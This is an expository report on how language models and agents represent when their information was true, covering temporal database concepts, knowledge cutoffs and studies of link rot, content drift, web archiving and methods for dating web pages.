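# Teaching language models to track when their information was true

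## What it means for a belief to carry a date

Developers train a large language model, a program that continues text, on an enormous sample of writing that spans many years and comes mostly from the web. Much of it was true when written but no longer is, because companies change leaders, laws lapse and software moves to new versions. The model keeps traces of this writing but mostly loses the dates, so it can give an answer that was right in 2023 as fluently as one that is right today. *Static Models, Dynamic World* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated knowledge among several failures of a fixed model in a changing world, along with inconsistent timelines and invented future events.

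In this field, a "belief" is just a statement that a system holds and will use, such as a row in a database, a note in an assistant's memory, or an answer a model gives when asked.

### One fact and its dates

In an invented example, Petra Novak is chief executive of Aldine Freight from 1 March 2024 until 30 June 2026. The sentence "Petra Novak heads Aldine Freight" acquires several dates between the time it becomes true and the time somebody acts on it.

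| Date | What happens | Name of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | Novak takes over | Start of valid time |
| 4 March 2024 | A trade magazine publishes an article about it | Publication date |
| 19 January 2025 | A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the article | Crawl date |
| 30 September 2025 | A developer stops adding text to a training set that includes the copy | Knowledge cutoff |
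| Winter 2025–26 | The developer trains a model on that set and releases it | Training and release |
| 1 July 2026 | Daniel Osei replaces Novak | End of valid time |
| 14 September 2026 | A user asks the model who heads the firm and gets "Petra Novak" | Date of the question |
| 16 September 2026 | An agent working from that answer sends Novak a contract to sign | Date of the action |

A later date in this list limits some of the earlier ones. A crawler can't copy an article before it exists, so the crawl date is the latest possible publication date, but a page copied in 2015 may come from the 1990s. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models on web text with yearly cutoffs and sorted the pages by crawl date. This was good enough to keep later text out of each model, but the crawl date is a poor guide to the age of what the pages contain. A publication date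 can also differ from the date a fact becomes true, since a journalist may announce an appointment weeks before it takes effect.

The article was accurate, the copy was faithful, and the training text was correct, but none of them mentioned the end of Novak's tenure because it had not happened yet. When the tenure ended, the model's answer became wrong even though nobody had changed it.

### Valid time, record time and two kinds of error

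Database designers faced this problem long before language models, because payroll offices and insurers need to know both what was true on a given day and what they believed was true. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) standardized the vocabulary, after forty specialists went through a draft at a workshop in 1993. It defines the valid time of a fact as "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality". For Novak, the valid time runs from 1 March 2024 up to, but not including, 1 July 2026, so Osei's period can begin on that day without a gap or an overlap.

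The glossary's other main term is transaction time, the period during which a database holds a fact as current. Some database products and standards call it system time. Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, renamed it record time because many readers found the older terms hard to follow, and this report uses that plainer name. A person usually has to supply valid time, which may lie in the future, as with a contract's end date. The database stamps record time itself, and record time cannot lie in the future or be changed afterwards. A record with both times is called bitemporal.

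In Fowler's payroll example, a firm pays an employee $100 a day from 1 January and runs the February payroll at that rate on the 25th. On 15 March the office is told that the rate rose to $211 on 15 February. On 4 April it learns that this was wrong and that the rate had risen to $255 on that date. The office's record of the rate for 25 February is therefore $100 before 15 March, $211 from 15 March to 3 April, and $255 from 4 April on. All three figures correctly report what the office believed at the time, which a tax inspector may want to know, but only $255 was the actual rate.

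The two figures were wrong for different reasons. The $100 figure was stale, meaning that it had once been true and the office kept using it after it stopped being true. The remedy for a stale belief is supersession, which replaces it with a later version but keeps the old one on record as true for its own period. The $211 figure was never true, so the office has to retract it.

A belief that has expired and one that was never true can lead to the same wrong answer. If the trade magazine had confused Novak with the finance director, the model would still answer "Petra Novak" in September 2026 and would still be wrong. But a supplier who wrote to Novak as chief executive in 2025 acted correctly if the fact expired later, and made a mistake if the magazine was wrong. A date gives a reader grounds to suspect that a belief has expired, but it doesn't help them detect an error in the original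 source.

With a full, dated list of office-holders, one can mechanically separate stale answers from answers that were never right. An answer is stale if it names someone who held the office earlier but doesn't hold it now. It was never right if it names someone who has never held the office. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sorted the answers of six models in roughly this way, using dated lists from the public database Wikidata. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model whose training data ends in September 2022, named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who does not appear in the club's list. Earlier work had classified both answers as fabrication.

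Logicians make a similar distinction. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish *update*, which changes a knowledge base to reflect changes in the world, from *revision*, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that the standard rules for revision need drastic changes before they can be used for update.

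It is not always possible to tell which of the two a new observation calls for. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* makes this objection with the example of a bird called Tweety. A reasoner who believed that Tweety had a broken wing has to give up that belief, either because the wing has healed or because it was never broken. Similarly, a model that reads only "Daniel Osei heads Aldine Freight" can't tell whether Novak has been replaced or never headed the company. The words "who succeeds Petra Novak" would settle the question, and reliable dates on both articles would at least make a succession the more likely explanation.

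### How a model learns text without its date

To prepare documents for training, the developer strips out menus and page code, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and shuffles the documents, so a blog post from 2011 may come right after a court ruling from 2025. Developers shuffle the documents because training changes the model a little after every batch of text, and a long run of similar text would skew the model toward that text and gradually erase what it had learned before.

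The model then works through the text one position at a time, using the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. After a very large number of these steps, the developer stops training and the weights stay as they are. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, describe this as the usual arrangement, in which the text is shuffled and the model's knowledge is frozen when training ends.

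A date enters this loop only if the text contains one. If the article about Novak reads "took over on Friday" and its date appeared only in the page header, the cleaning step may well have removed the date.

Suppose Novak's predecessor, Lars Holm, ran the firm from 2009 to 2024, and the training text completes "the chief executive of Aldine Freight is" with Holm's name 900 times and Novak's 100 times. If nothing else distinguishes these sentences, and the model gives Holm probability p and Novak 1 − p, the total training penalty is −900 log p − 100 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. The model therefore favours Holm nine to one at a time when Novak has the job, because the penalty depends on how often each name appears, not how recently.

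*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) calls this effect averaging. In its example, a model reads both that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, and ends up with low confidence in either. The paper studied models that fill gaps in a text, a task closely related to next-word prediction. A model trained without dates often answered with whichever name had been most prominent over the training years. The calculation leaves out the other signs of their period that tend to surround sentences about Holm in real text. A model can pick those up, so a question that mentions a year may shift the odds. Ordinary training usually leaves no date attached to a belief, but it can leave some trace of time.

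The only date developers publish is the knowledge cutoff, after which a model's training text contains nothing. Things that first appear after the cutoff are missing from that text. In an example from Yan and colleagues, their model with the 2024 cutoff invents a description of Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025. Things that change after the cutoff are harder to catch, because the model gives an answer that used to be right.

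A cutoff also doesn't guarantee that the model is current up to that day. Fabre and colleagues observe that models' factual knowledge often lags several years behind the newest text in their training data. Tuchel left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020, so Llama-2's answer was already out of date at the model's own cutoff. A model's effective cutoff on a subject is the date up to which its answers are in fact current, and it can differ from one subject to the next.

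### Where an agent gets its facts

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues with the result in its prompt, the text it receives as input. A fact can reach such an agent from four sources, each of which stores different dates.

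The weights keep no date for any single fact. All they have is the cutoff, which covers everything at once.

The agent gets documents through retrieval, which fetches them and places them in the prompt before the model answers. A fetched page often has a publication date in its metadata. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for agents that make forecasts, dates its news articles by publication or modification metadata, or by crawl date if there is none. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) notes that such dates are often "noisy, missing, or inconsistent", and a program that puts only the body of the page into the prompt leaves out even a good date. If a document gives its valid time at all, it does so in the text, not the metadata.

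A stored memory is a note that the system saved in an earlier session. It normally keeps the time of writing, which is the start of its record time. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, objects that commercial memory systems merge the time of a conversation with the time of the events discussed in it. Separate fields alone do not prevent this. Niksarli and Baheti's store has a field for each kind of time, but in their tests they set the start of valid time to the session date. If a user mentions in September that Novak left in June, a store run this way dates the departure to September. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), at least keep superseded entries and mark them as such.

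The last source is an earlier message, from the user or from another agent. Its place in the conversation shows the order of events, and the application usually logs a clock time, though that time may not reach the prompt. The clock time can mislead because a recent message may contain old information. For example, if one agent takes Novak's name from its weights and passes it on in September 2026, the receiving agent gets a message a few seconds old containing a fact that rests on an article from March 2024. The fact looks new again each time an agent passes it on.

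### Three tasks

Representing the date is the most basic task. A system that can do this answers "Holm" for January 2024 and "Novak" for 2025. For September 2026, it answers "Osei" if it has a newer source, and otherwise gives an answer that allows for a change since the cutoff.

Rather than act on an expired fact, the agent with the contract should look the name up again before sending anything, or stop and ask if it cannot. But checking everything would also be a mistake. Dhingra and colleagues point out that the capital of Alaska is unlikely to change in twenty years, while its governor twenty years from now is nearly impossible to predict. So the agent needs to know roughly how fast a kind of fact changes, as well as how old its copy is.

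Telling others how old a fact is matters because the next reader, human or program, often has no other way to find out. Unlike "Novak" alone, "Novak, according to an article of March 2024" lets the reader judge whether the name is still current. A fuller version adds a validity boundary, which states when the evidence stops applying.

A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. It can give the right name for every year in a quiz and still send the contract to Novak. An assistant that adds the same warning about its cutoff to every answer gives users some information, but it hasn't dated any particular fact.

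Different kinds of evidence bear on whether a model can represent when its information was true, whether it declines to act on outdated information, and whether it tells others how old a fact is. Long-term studies of web pages document how pages vanish, change and acquire wrong dates, which limits what any model could represent, since it cannot learn a date that its sources have lost. Training experiments vary how dates reach a model, so they can show cause. Measurements of a model's internal activity can show that a signal about time is present, but showing that the answers depend on it takes a further experiment. Question sets test the same ability using only the model's answers. The closest evidence on declining to act comes from tests that give a model an outdated document or a superseded memory, or let time pass during a task, and then record what the model does. Evidence on how well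 systems tell others the age of a fact has to come from what deployed assistants write to their users.

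## How web pages vanish and change: long-term studies

To check a fact against its source on the web, a reader needs the source as it was when somebody cited it. The address may no longer return the page, which is called *link rot*, or it may still work but return content that has changed since the citation, which is called *content drift*. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, use the term *reference rot* for the two together.

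Link rot is easy to notice because the reader gets an error message. After content drift, the reader gets a page that looks ordinary. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016) that the reader then can't tell whether the page matches what the author cited.

### Counting dead pages

Koehler (2002), in *Web page change and persistence*, tracked a fixed set of 361 web pages for more than four years. Koehler chose the pages at random from a search engine's index in December 1996 and checked them weekly with link-testing software. By February 2001, only 124 (34%) still responded. Koehler estimated the half-life, the time it takes for half of such a set to disappear, at about two years.

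Other researchers studied links in published articles, which come with a starting date. Spinellis (2003), in *The Decay and Failures of Web References*, collected 4,224 web addresses from articles that two computing magazines had published between 1995 and 1999. A program tried to download each address in June 2000, and Spinellis assumed that any page that came back was the right one. About 27% of the addresses failed. When they were grouped by age, about 20% had stopped working a year after publication, and another 10% of the original set failed in each of the next three years, a half-life of about four years. Spinellis repeated the test in August 2002 and found that newer links were lasting longer. Close to 60% of the addresses from 1998 still worked after four years.

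McCown, Chan and colleagues, in *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, estimated that web addresses cited in a magazine about digital libraries had a half-life of about ten years. They tested 4,387 addresses three times a week for 25 weeks in 2004 and 2005, and the share that failed rose from 28% to 30%. The ten-year estimate comes from comparing links of different ages at the last check.

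In *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) published the best-known recent count of ordinary web pages that have vanished. They sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, using Common Crawl, a public store of web copies, and tried to open them all in the autumn of 2023. They counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes. By this cautious test, 25% of all the pages were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013, about 20% for those from 2021 and 8% for those from 2023. Nearly two thirds of the missing pages were from sites that were still running.

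A larger study found a much higher share of dead addresses. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that researchers at Old Dominion University sampled 27.3 million addresses from the index of the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of old web pages. The addresses dated from 1996 to 2021, and about 65% of them were dead in 2023.

Even sites built to preserve documents disappear. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) checked the online repositories where European universities and research bodies store papers and data. More than 20% of the repositories were dead, as were more than 40% of the interfaces that let other programs read them. About 12,000 scholarly works refer to material at these dead locations.

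### Why the rates differ

The studies used different kinds of samples. McCown and colleagues suggest that people who write about digital libraries may choose durable links because they often care about preservation. They also point to a shorter wait between writing and publication for the articles in their sample. Links can die while an article is in press, so the shorter wait may explain why they found only 6% of links dead after a year, while Spinellis found 20%.

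The studies also start tracking pages at different ages. A page found in a bulk crawl may already be years old and have survived the period in which many pages vanish, so a sample of such pages understates how quickly new ones disappear. Chapekis and colleagues avoided this problem on Twitter by collecting nearly five million posts as users published them in spring 2023. By mid-June, 18% were no longer publicly visible, and half of those had disappeared within six days.

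Some of the figures count different things, so they can't be compared directly. In the Pew study, 5% of the links on news pages were broken, but 23% of the pages had at least one broken link, because a typical page has many links.

A test for dead pages can count a dead address as live or treat content that has moved as lost. *Is This a Good Title?* (Klein, Shipman and Nelson, 2010) describes the website of a 2006 conference whose address later showed unrelated content, probably because the organisers let the domain name lapse and somebody else took it over. A program that looks only for error codes would count that address as live. The conference pages had moved to a new address, where a search for their title found them. Link rot overstates how much content has gone for good, because some missing pages can still be found elsewhere. In an older study that the same paper cites, between 23%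 and 53% of the links in computer science papers, depending on the year, were invalid, but a partly manual search cut the missing share to 3%. Macgregor and Davidson also found "zombie" repositories, which had reopened at a new address without redirecting visitors from the old one.

### Why a single half-life misleads

A half-life describes a collection well only if pages of every age are equally likely to vanish, as the exponential model assumes. Koehler's pages did not fit this assumption. With a half-life of two years, about 24% of them should have survived to February 2001 and 11% to May 2003. Instead, 34% (124 pages) survived to February 2001, and 122 pages still remained in May 2003.

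An invented collection shows how this can happen. Suppose half of its pages have a half-life of six months and the other half have a half-life of twenty years. After two years, about 6% of the short-lived pages and 93% of the long-lived ones remain. Half of the collection has gone, so an observer would report a half-life of two years and expect a quarter of the pages to remain after four years and an eighth after six. In fact, 44% and 41% would remain, because nearly all of the pages left after two years are long-lived.

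Koehler's original set was about half navigation pages, such as home pages and menus, and half content pages. By May 2003, navigation pages made up 72% of the surviving pages, because content pages, which hold most of the information, had disappeared faster.

The Pew figures also suggest that pages vanish more slowly as they age. If pages had kept vanishing at the pace of the 2021 sample, which lost a fifth in about two and a half years, roughly 60% of the 2013 sample would have been gone by late 2023, but only 38% was. This comparison is rougher than Koehler's because it compares different groups of pages, and the 2013 pages may have been more durable to begin with. The Old Dominion researchers also found that most addresses stop working in their first few years, while some of the oldest still work. The digital library links, however, failed at a fairly steady 5% a year.

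Pages also vanish in batches when an owner decides to remove them. *Humming along in an old church, the Internet Archive is more relevant* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the Internet Archive had counted about 73,000 US government pages that disappeared in the first six weeks of the new administration, a loss that average rates from earlier years would not have predicted.

### Pages that stay but change

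To measure drift, researchers need to know what a page contained when an author cited it, and they can usually find that out only from a web archive. But archives copy pages on their own schedules, so the nearest copy may come from months before or after the citation.

Klein and colleagues examined more than a million references to ordinary web pages in scientific, technical and medical articles published from 1997 to 2012. As a rule of thumb, they accepted an archived copy as representative if it was dated within 14 days of the article's publication. They called an article "infected" if at least one of its references was dead or had no such copy. They estimated that about one in five recent articles was infected, and seven in ten of those that cited web pages.

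The one-in-five figure is a share of articles, but people sometimes misread it. Macgregor and Davidson, for instance, cite it as a fifth of links. For links, Klein and Van de Sompel report that 13% to 22% were dead less than two years after publication. The one-in-five figure also doesn't show that any page had changed. An article could count as infected even if all its links still led to the original text, because no archive had copied one of the pages at the right time.

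Jones and colleagues returned to the same 1,059,742 references with a stricter method. For each one, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy before the article's publication and the first copy after it. If the text of the two copies matched perfectly on four measures of similarity, they assumed the page had not changed in between and treated the copy as the version the author had cited. About 30% of the references passed this test. In August 2015 they fetched the live pages for these references and found that 21% returned nothing. Of the 241,091 others whose text they could compare, 76% had changed.

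That 76% includes very small changes, because anything short of a perfect match counted as drift. Among references from 2012, only about 25% still led to exactly the same text three years later. When Jones and colleagues counted any similarity score above 80 out of 100 as a match, the share rose to between 60% and 70%, depending on the collection. A study of US Supreme Court opinions, which they cite for comparison, used human judgement instead and found that about half of the links no longer led to the material the justices had meant. McCown and colleagues compared only file sizes and found that just 16% of their addresses changed by more than one kilobyte over 25 weeks. Rotating advertisements were the main cause among the changed pages they inspected.

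Jones and colleagues could test a reference only if its page looked the same on two archive visits, so their sample is also skewed towards pages that change slowly and pages that archives visit often. Their drift rate may therefore not hold for the other 70% of references.

### Gone, changed or no longer true

None of these researchers checked whether the facts on the pages were still true, which is a separate question from whether a page has changed or disappeared. For example, Osei replaces Novak at Aldine Freight on 1 July 2026. A page that names Novak in the job could be deleted or reworded before that date, while Novak still holds it, or stay unchanged after that date, when it is out of date.

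| What happens | Does the page still answer? | Has its text changed? | Does Novak still head the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In May 2025 the trade magazine closes and its website goes offline | No | No page left to compare | Yes |
| In May 2025 the magazine puts a new footer under its old articles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In July 2026 the magazine leaves its 2024 article as it was | Yes | No | No |
| In July 2026 the firm puts Osei's name on its own website | Yes | Yes | No |

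The third case is the most dangerous for a reader who assumes that a working link means the information is current. News articles normally stay as they were on the day of publication, and they should, because they are a record of that day. Jones and colleagues show an astronomer's page at the University of Hawaii that had not changed in 19 years. A reader cannot tell from this whether later measurements have replaced its contents.

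The tests for drift are also poor at identifying the changes that matter. A test of file size would miss the swap of names on the firm's website, because "Petra Novak" and "Daniel Osei" have the same number of characters. The strict text comparison would very likely catch it, but would give it much the same score as a new footer. The most-cited address in the Jones study, with 6,697 references, was the home page of R, a programming language for statistics. Its text is bound to change with new releases, but most authors who cite it probably mean the software, not the wording of the page. Jones and colleagues accept that drift may matter less for such links.

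These figures therefore can't be used to measure how quickly facts change, but they do describe the material from which developers build training text. A crawl collects pages that are available when it runs, so it can contain both the magazine's old article and the firm's updated page, but it lacks sources that had already vanished.

### Snapshots, Memento and links that carry a date

Archivists cannot make other people keep their pages online, so they store dated copies called snapshots. Under the Memento protocol, a program sends an archive a page's original address and a date, and the archive returns its snapshot closest to that date. An aggregator sends the same request to many archives and returns the closest snapshot among them. That snapshot may still be years from the requested date, and its own date shows when the page was crawled, not when it was written.

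An author can avoid a long gap by asking an archive to copy a page at the moment of citing it. Many authors then cite the archive's address instead of the original one. Klein and colleagues object that the link then fails if that archive closes, and that without the original address a reader cannot look for copies elsewhere. Klein and Van de Sompel recommend Robust Links, which carry the original address, the address of the snapshot and the date of copying. If the snapshot disappears, the original address and the date are enough to send a Memento request to every other archive. A Robust Link records what a page contained on a given day, but the reader still has to find out whether the information is true now.

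Archived snapshots preserve many of the pages that have disappeared. The Internet Archive looked up the full Pew collection of 5.4 million addresses, which also includes links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About 26% of them were dead. The Wayback Machine held copies of roughly three fifths of these, so about one address in ten had vanished from both the live web and the Archive. Coverage was lower for older pages, at only 38% of the dead pages from 2013. The Archive had copies of almost all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, but this is an artefact, because it had added recent data from Common Crawl, the source of the sample, to its own collection. Volunteers and automated programs have also used the Archive's copies to help repair more than 30 million broken links on Wikipedia and other wikis.

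The Archive counted an address as recovered if it held any copy at all, whatever its date or content. Far fewer references count as recovered under the stricter standard of Jones and colleagues. They obtained copies from before and after publication for 64% of their references, but could confirm the cited text for only 30%. For another 18% they found neither a live page nor a snapshot that passed their test. Some of these may still have snapshots that failed the test, so their claim that all trace of these references has vanished is too strong.

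The share of references with a confirmed snapshot in a web archive rose from about 12% for articles published in 1997 to 42% around 2004, then fell to 30% by 2012, even though archives were crawling more by then. Jones and colleagues suggest that authors may have been citing new pages faster than archives could copy them, or that the pages had begun to change faster than archives revisited them.

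Archives now also have trouble accessing some pages. In the Pew collection, 18% of addresses still worked but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive says it cannot bring that share to zero, for reasons that include sites that block automated visitors, login pages, paywalls and its own limited resources. It does not estimate how much coverage it loses to each. If a publisher blocks archive crawlers and later deletes an article, there may be no public copy left from which to recover its text or date.

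## How a document's date is established, and how often it is wrong

A web page may lack a usable date. Some pages show no date, some give only a month, and some show several dates without making clear which one applies to the text. Anyone who needs the date then has to infer it.

### Dating by bounds

Historians date an undated letter by finding the earliest and latest dates its author could have written it. The letter can't be older than the latest event it mentions (the *terminus post quem*) or newer than its first known copy (the *terminus ante quem*). The same reasoning works for web pages.

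Suppose a page mentions an event of 12 May 2021, its first archived copy dates from 3 August 2021, and its server gives February 2026 as the date of the last modification. If the archived copy contains the sentence about the event, somebody wrote that sentence in the 83 days between 12 May and 3 August 2021, and a guess in the middle of that window would be at most six weeks off. Using the server's date would place the sentence more than four years too late. That date may reflect a real edit, a new footer, or a server that rebuilds the page for every visitor.

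The earlier limit holds only if the text treats the event as past, since a page can announce an event months ahead. The later limit covers only text that appears in the archived copy. If the sentence is missing from the August copy, somebody added it afterwards, and the reader has to look for the first copy that includes it. Both limits apply only to the sentence, not to the whole page. A page that went online in 2015 could have gained one sentence in June 2021, and an old article can look new because a sidebar shows this week's headlines.

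When an archive holds many copies of a page, a program can narrow down when each passage was added. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes earlier work that did this by binary search. The program checks for the passage in a copy from the middle of the series, discards the half that can't contain its first appearance, and repeats. The passage was added between the last copy without it and the first copy with it. SalahEldeen and Nelson used the same search to find when a link first appeared on CNN.com, and needed fewer than 15 steps to search more than 23,000 archived copies. The method assumes that a passage stays on the page once added, and the two copies can still be more than a year apart if the archive rarely saved the page.

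### Dates in the address and the page's code

Publishers often supply a date. Klein, Balakireva and Van de Sompel (2018), in *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections*, needed dates for pages about disasters and mass shootings. For pages on the live web, they first checked the address, where many news sites put the date, such as "2017/12/09" on CNN. They then searched the page's code, where publishers embed dates for other programs to read. A New York Times article gave its time of publication to the second. If neither gave a date, they looked for the first mention of the address on Twitter or on Bitly, a service that shortens web addresses. They dropped any page that still had no date, so a collection built this way underrepresents pages that are hard to date.

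The accuracy of these dates depends on the publisher's practice. The date in a web address usually stays the same when an editor rewrites the article. Some news sites republish an old article under a new date, so its stated publication date falls after its first archived copy. A reader can catch this error by checking the archived copy, but many pages have none.

The program *htmldate* (Barbaresi, 2020) extracts dates from web pages. It checks the page's header for standard date fields, then the rest of the code for elements that usually hold a date, and finally the visible text. Its fast mode accepts only precise patterns in the text, while its extensive mode collects every possible date and picks the most plausible. By default it returns the original publication date, but a user can ask for the date of the last update instead.

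htmldate's *Evaluation* of June 2026 compares the program with rival tools on 1,000 pages and counts a date as correct only if it is the right day. Its precision and recall scores work out at roughly these numbers of pages:

| Tool | Right day | Wrong day | No date found |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive mode | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast mode | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
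| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |

The extensive mode finds a date for almost every page, but it also gets a few more dates wrong. A developer who would rather have no date than a wrong one might prefer the fast mode, or even goose3.

The true error rate on the web is probably higher, because the test includes only pages whose date a person could clearly identify. Most of the pages are in German, and the project that wrote htmldate also runs the test. The program's extensive mode scored 86.5% in the previous run, in 2023, and nearly four points higher in 2026. Most of that gain probably comes from corrections made to the test's reference dates between the two runs, because two rival programs whose version numbers had not changed also gained about three points.

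### The server's Last-Modified header

A web server can send a page with a Last-Modified header, which is meant to give the time the page last changed. This time can be accurate for a page stored as a file. But many servers now generate pages on request, and the header then often gives the time of the request.

Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, measured how common this is. Only about 17% of the responses in the crawls had the header. Thompson took 7.4 million pages with the header, crawled on two days in September 2023, and subtracted the crawl time from the stated modification time. The difference was zero seconds for 53% of the pages and at most three seconds for 70%, so for most pages with the header, it gave the time of the crawler's visit. Some of the remaining values were off by a whole number of hours, as one would expect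 from servers that give local time without naming the time zone.

SalahEldeen and Nelson add that many servers are deliberately set to return recent dates so that search engines will keep crawling their pages. They also give an example from their own research group's blog, where a post's address contains the date 11 February 2012 but the server's header gave 27 February 2013. Clausen (2004) had already found, in *Concerning Etags and Datestamps*, that the signals meant to show whether the front pages of Danish websites had changed were "frequently either missing or wrong".

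If a page's Last-Modified date is genuine, nothing on the page is newer than that date. When the date is long before the crawl, it sets a much tighter limit than the crawl date does. It still doesn't show when the text was written, because changing one comma can reset it.

### First copies and first mentions

Other evidence comes from outside the page. An archive may have copied it, someone may have posted its address on social media, or another page may have linked to it. These things normally happen only after the page exists, so the page should be no newer than the earliest of them.

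SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool on this principle. It gathers dates from six sources and returns the earliest. For the website of the Memento project, it found the following:

| Trace | Date |
|---|---|
| First copy in a web archive | 30 September 2009 |
| First tweet, found through the search service Topsy | 9 November 2009 |
| Google's crawl date | 16 November 2009 |
| First appearance of a link on another page | 16 January 2011 |
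| First shortening of the address by Bitly | 24 March 2011 |
| Last-Modified header | 20 April 2012 |

The tool therefore estimated that the site dated from 30 September 2009. The header alone would have given a date more than two and a half years later.

A test of the tool used 1,200 pages with known dates, 100 from each of twelve sources, including news sites, blogs, YouTube and long-standing domains. The true dates came from feeds, site maps and the pages themselves. The tool found a date for 910 pages (76%). It got the day right for 393, which is 33% of all the pages and 43% of those it dated. Google supplied the closest date for 370 pages, Topsy for 236, web archives for 152 and links from other pages for only three.

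It is hard to rely on their further claim that the results suffer most without Topsy, the archives or the Last-Modified header. They measure error as the area under a curve, so smaller is better, but in their table the area shrinks when they remove any of these sources. The test also favours pages that spread quickly on social media, and Topsy has since closed.

SalahEldeen and Nelson argue that archives alone would not be enough, because archives miss many pages, often reach the others late, and sometimes hold back new copies for six to twelve months. The Internet Archive found copies of about 72% of the Pew addresses in the Wayback Machine, so more than a quarter had no copy there to date them by. The date of a first copy also depends on how much the archive was collecting at the time. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025) groups 92 million addresses by the year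 of their first copy and finds more in later years, partly because the Archive's speed and capacity had grown. Under this grouping, a page from 1999 that the Archive first copied in 2012 counts as a 2012 page.

Taking the earliest date from several sources lets a single date that is too early override all the correct ones. This can happen when a new owner takes over an old web address, because the archive's first copy then shows a different page.

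### Dating from wording

If a text has no address, code or outside traces, its words are the only evidence of its date. Most words only make certain years more likely, but some set a firm limit. The World Health Organization introduced the name COVID-19 on 11 February 2020, so a text that uses it must be from that day or later.

The early statistical approach divides a collection of dated texts by year and counts how often each word occurs in each. For an undated document, it then gives every year *t* a score:

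score(*t*) = log P(*t*) + Σ *n*(*w*) log P(*w* | *t*)

Here P(*t*) is the probability of the year before anyone reads the document, *n*(*w*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in it, and P(*w* | *t*) is the frequency of that word in texts from year *t*. The method picks the year with the highest score. If a word was fifty times as common in 2021 as in 2019, one occurrence multiplies the odds of 2021 over 2019 by 50, and two multiply them by 2,500. The second figure is far too high, because a writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again whatever the year. The method can also date a text to the period it describes instead of the year it was written. For example, a history of the 2020 lockdowns written in 2026 contains much of the vocabulary of 2020.

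Neural models replace the word counts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the whole text. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* uses ten versions of one network, each tuned to a different period. It joins the ten embeddings of each document and trains a simple classifier to predict the date from them. The classifier chose the right year among four (2018 to 2021) 76.6% of the time, and the right month among twelve 27.4% of the time. With a single network without this tuning, the figures were 50.2% and 22.2%. Random guessing would give 25% and 8.3%.

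The wording therefore carries some information about time, but the task was much easier than dating an arbitrary web page, which could come from any year in a thirty-year span. The networks also learned their periods from copies of Wikipedia made at different times, with a focus on new or changed material, so they may do worse on other kinds of writing. A date guessed from wording can be too early or too late, whereas archive copies and first mentions normally give dates that are too late.

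### Archived pages that mix several days

Even an archived copy with an exact time stamp may not show a page as it was at that time. A web page is usually a main file that lists the images, style files and other parts that the browser must load. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) compares this to a book whose photographs arrive only when the reader opens it. An archive's crawler rarely fetches all the parts together, so the archive fills any gaps with copies from other days but shows the reader only the main file's time stamp.

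One example is a weather forecast page whose main file the Internet Archive copied on 9 December 2004. The archive copied the page's 128 other parts at different times, the earliest almost two months before the main file and the latest more than eight years after it. As a result, the archived page showed icons for cloud and a chance of rain, copied within a day of the main file, next to a satellite image of clear skies from nine months later.

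A part of an archived page may be the right version even if the archive copied it on a different day from the main file. Ainsworth and colleagues check this by comparing the part's modification and copy dates with the time the crawler fetched the main file. If the server gave a modification date before that time and the archive copied the part after it, the part already existed in that form when the crawler fetched the main file. If both dates are later, the part is from the wrong time. A later copy without a modification date is probably wrong. An earlier copy may or may not be right, because the part could have changed before the crawler fetched the main file.

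The three researchers then applied these rules on a large scale in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015). They found that at most 17.9% of archived pages were both complete and consistent in time, and at most 38.7% were consistent in time if missing parts were ignored. According to their talk *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages* (2015), they started from 4,000 addresses, found 2,756 of them in archives, and took one copy a month, which gave 82,425 archived pages with about 20 parts each.

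An archived page fails the test if a single part is missing, or if the dates can't prove that every part belongs, so the title doesn't mean that four out of five archived pages are false. On an average page, about 24% of the parts were missing and only 5.3% were provably from the wrong time. According to the talk, at least 5% of pages contain a part from the wrong time. The true share could be much higher, since a page counts even if only one of its twenty images is wrong.

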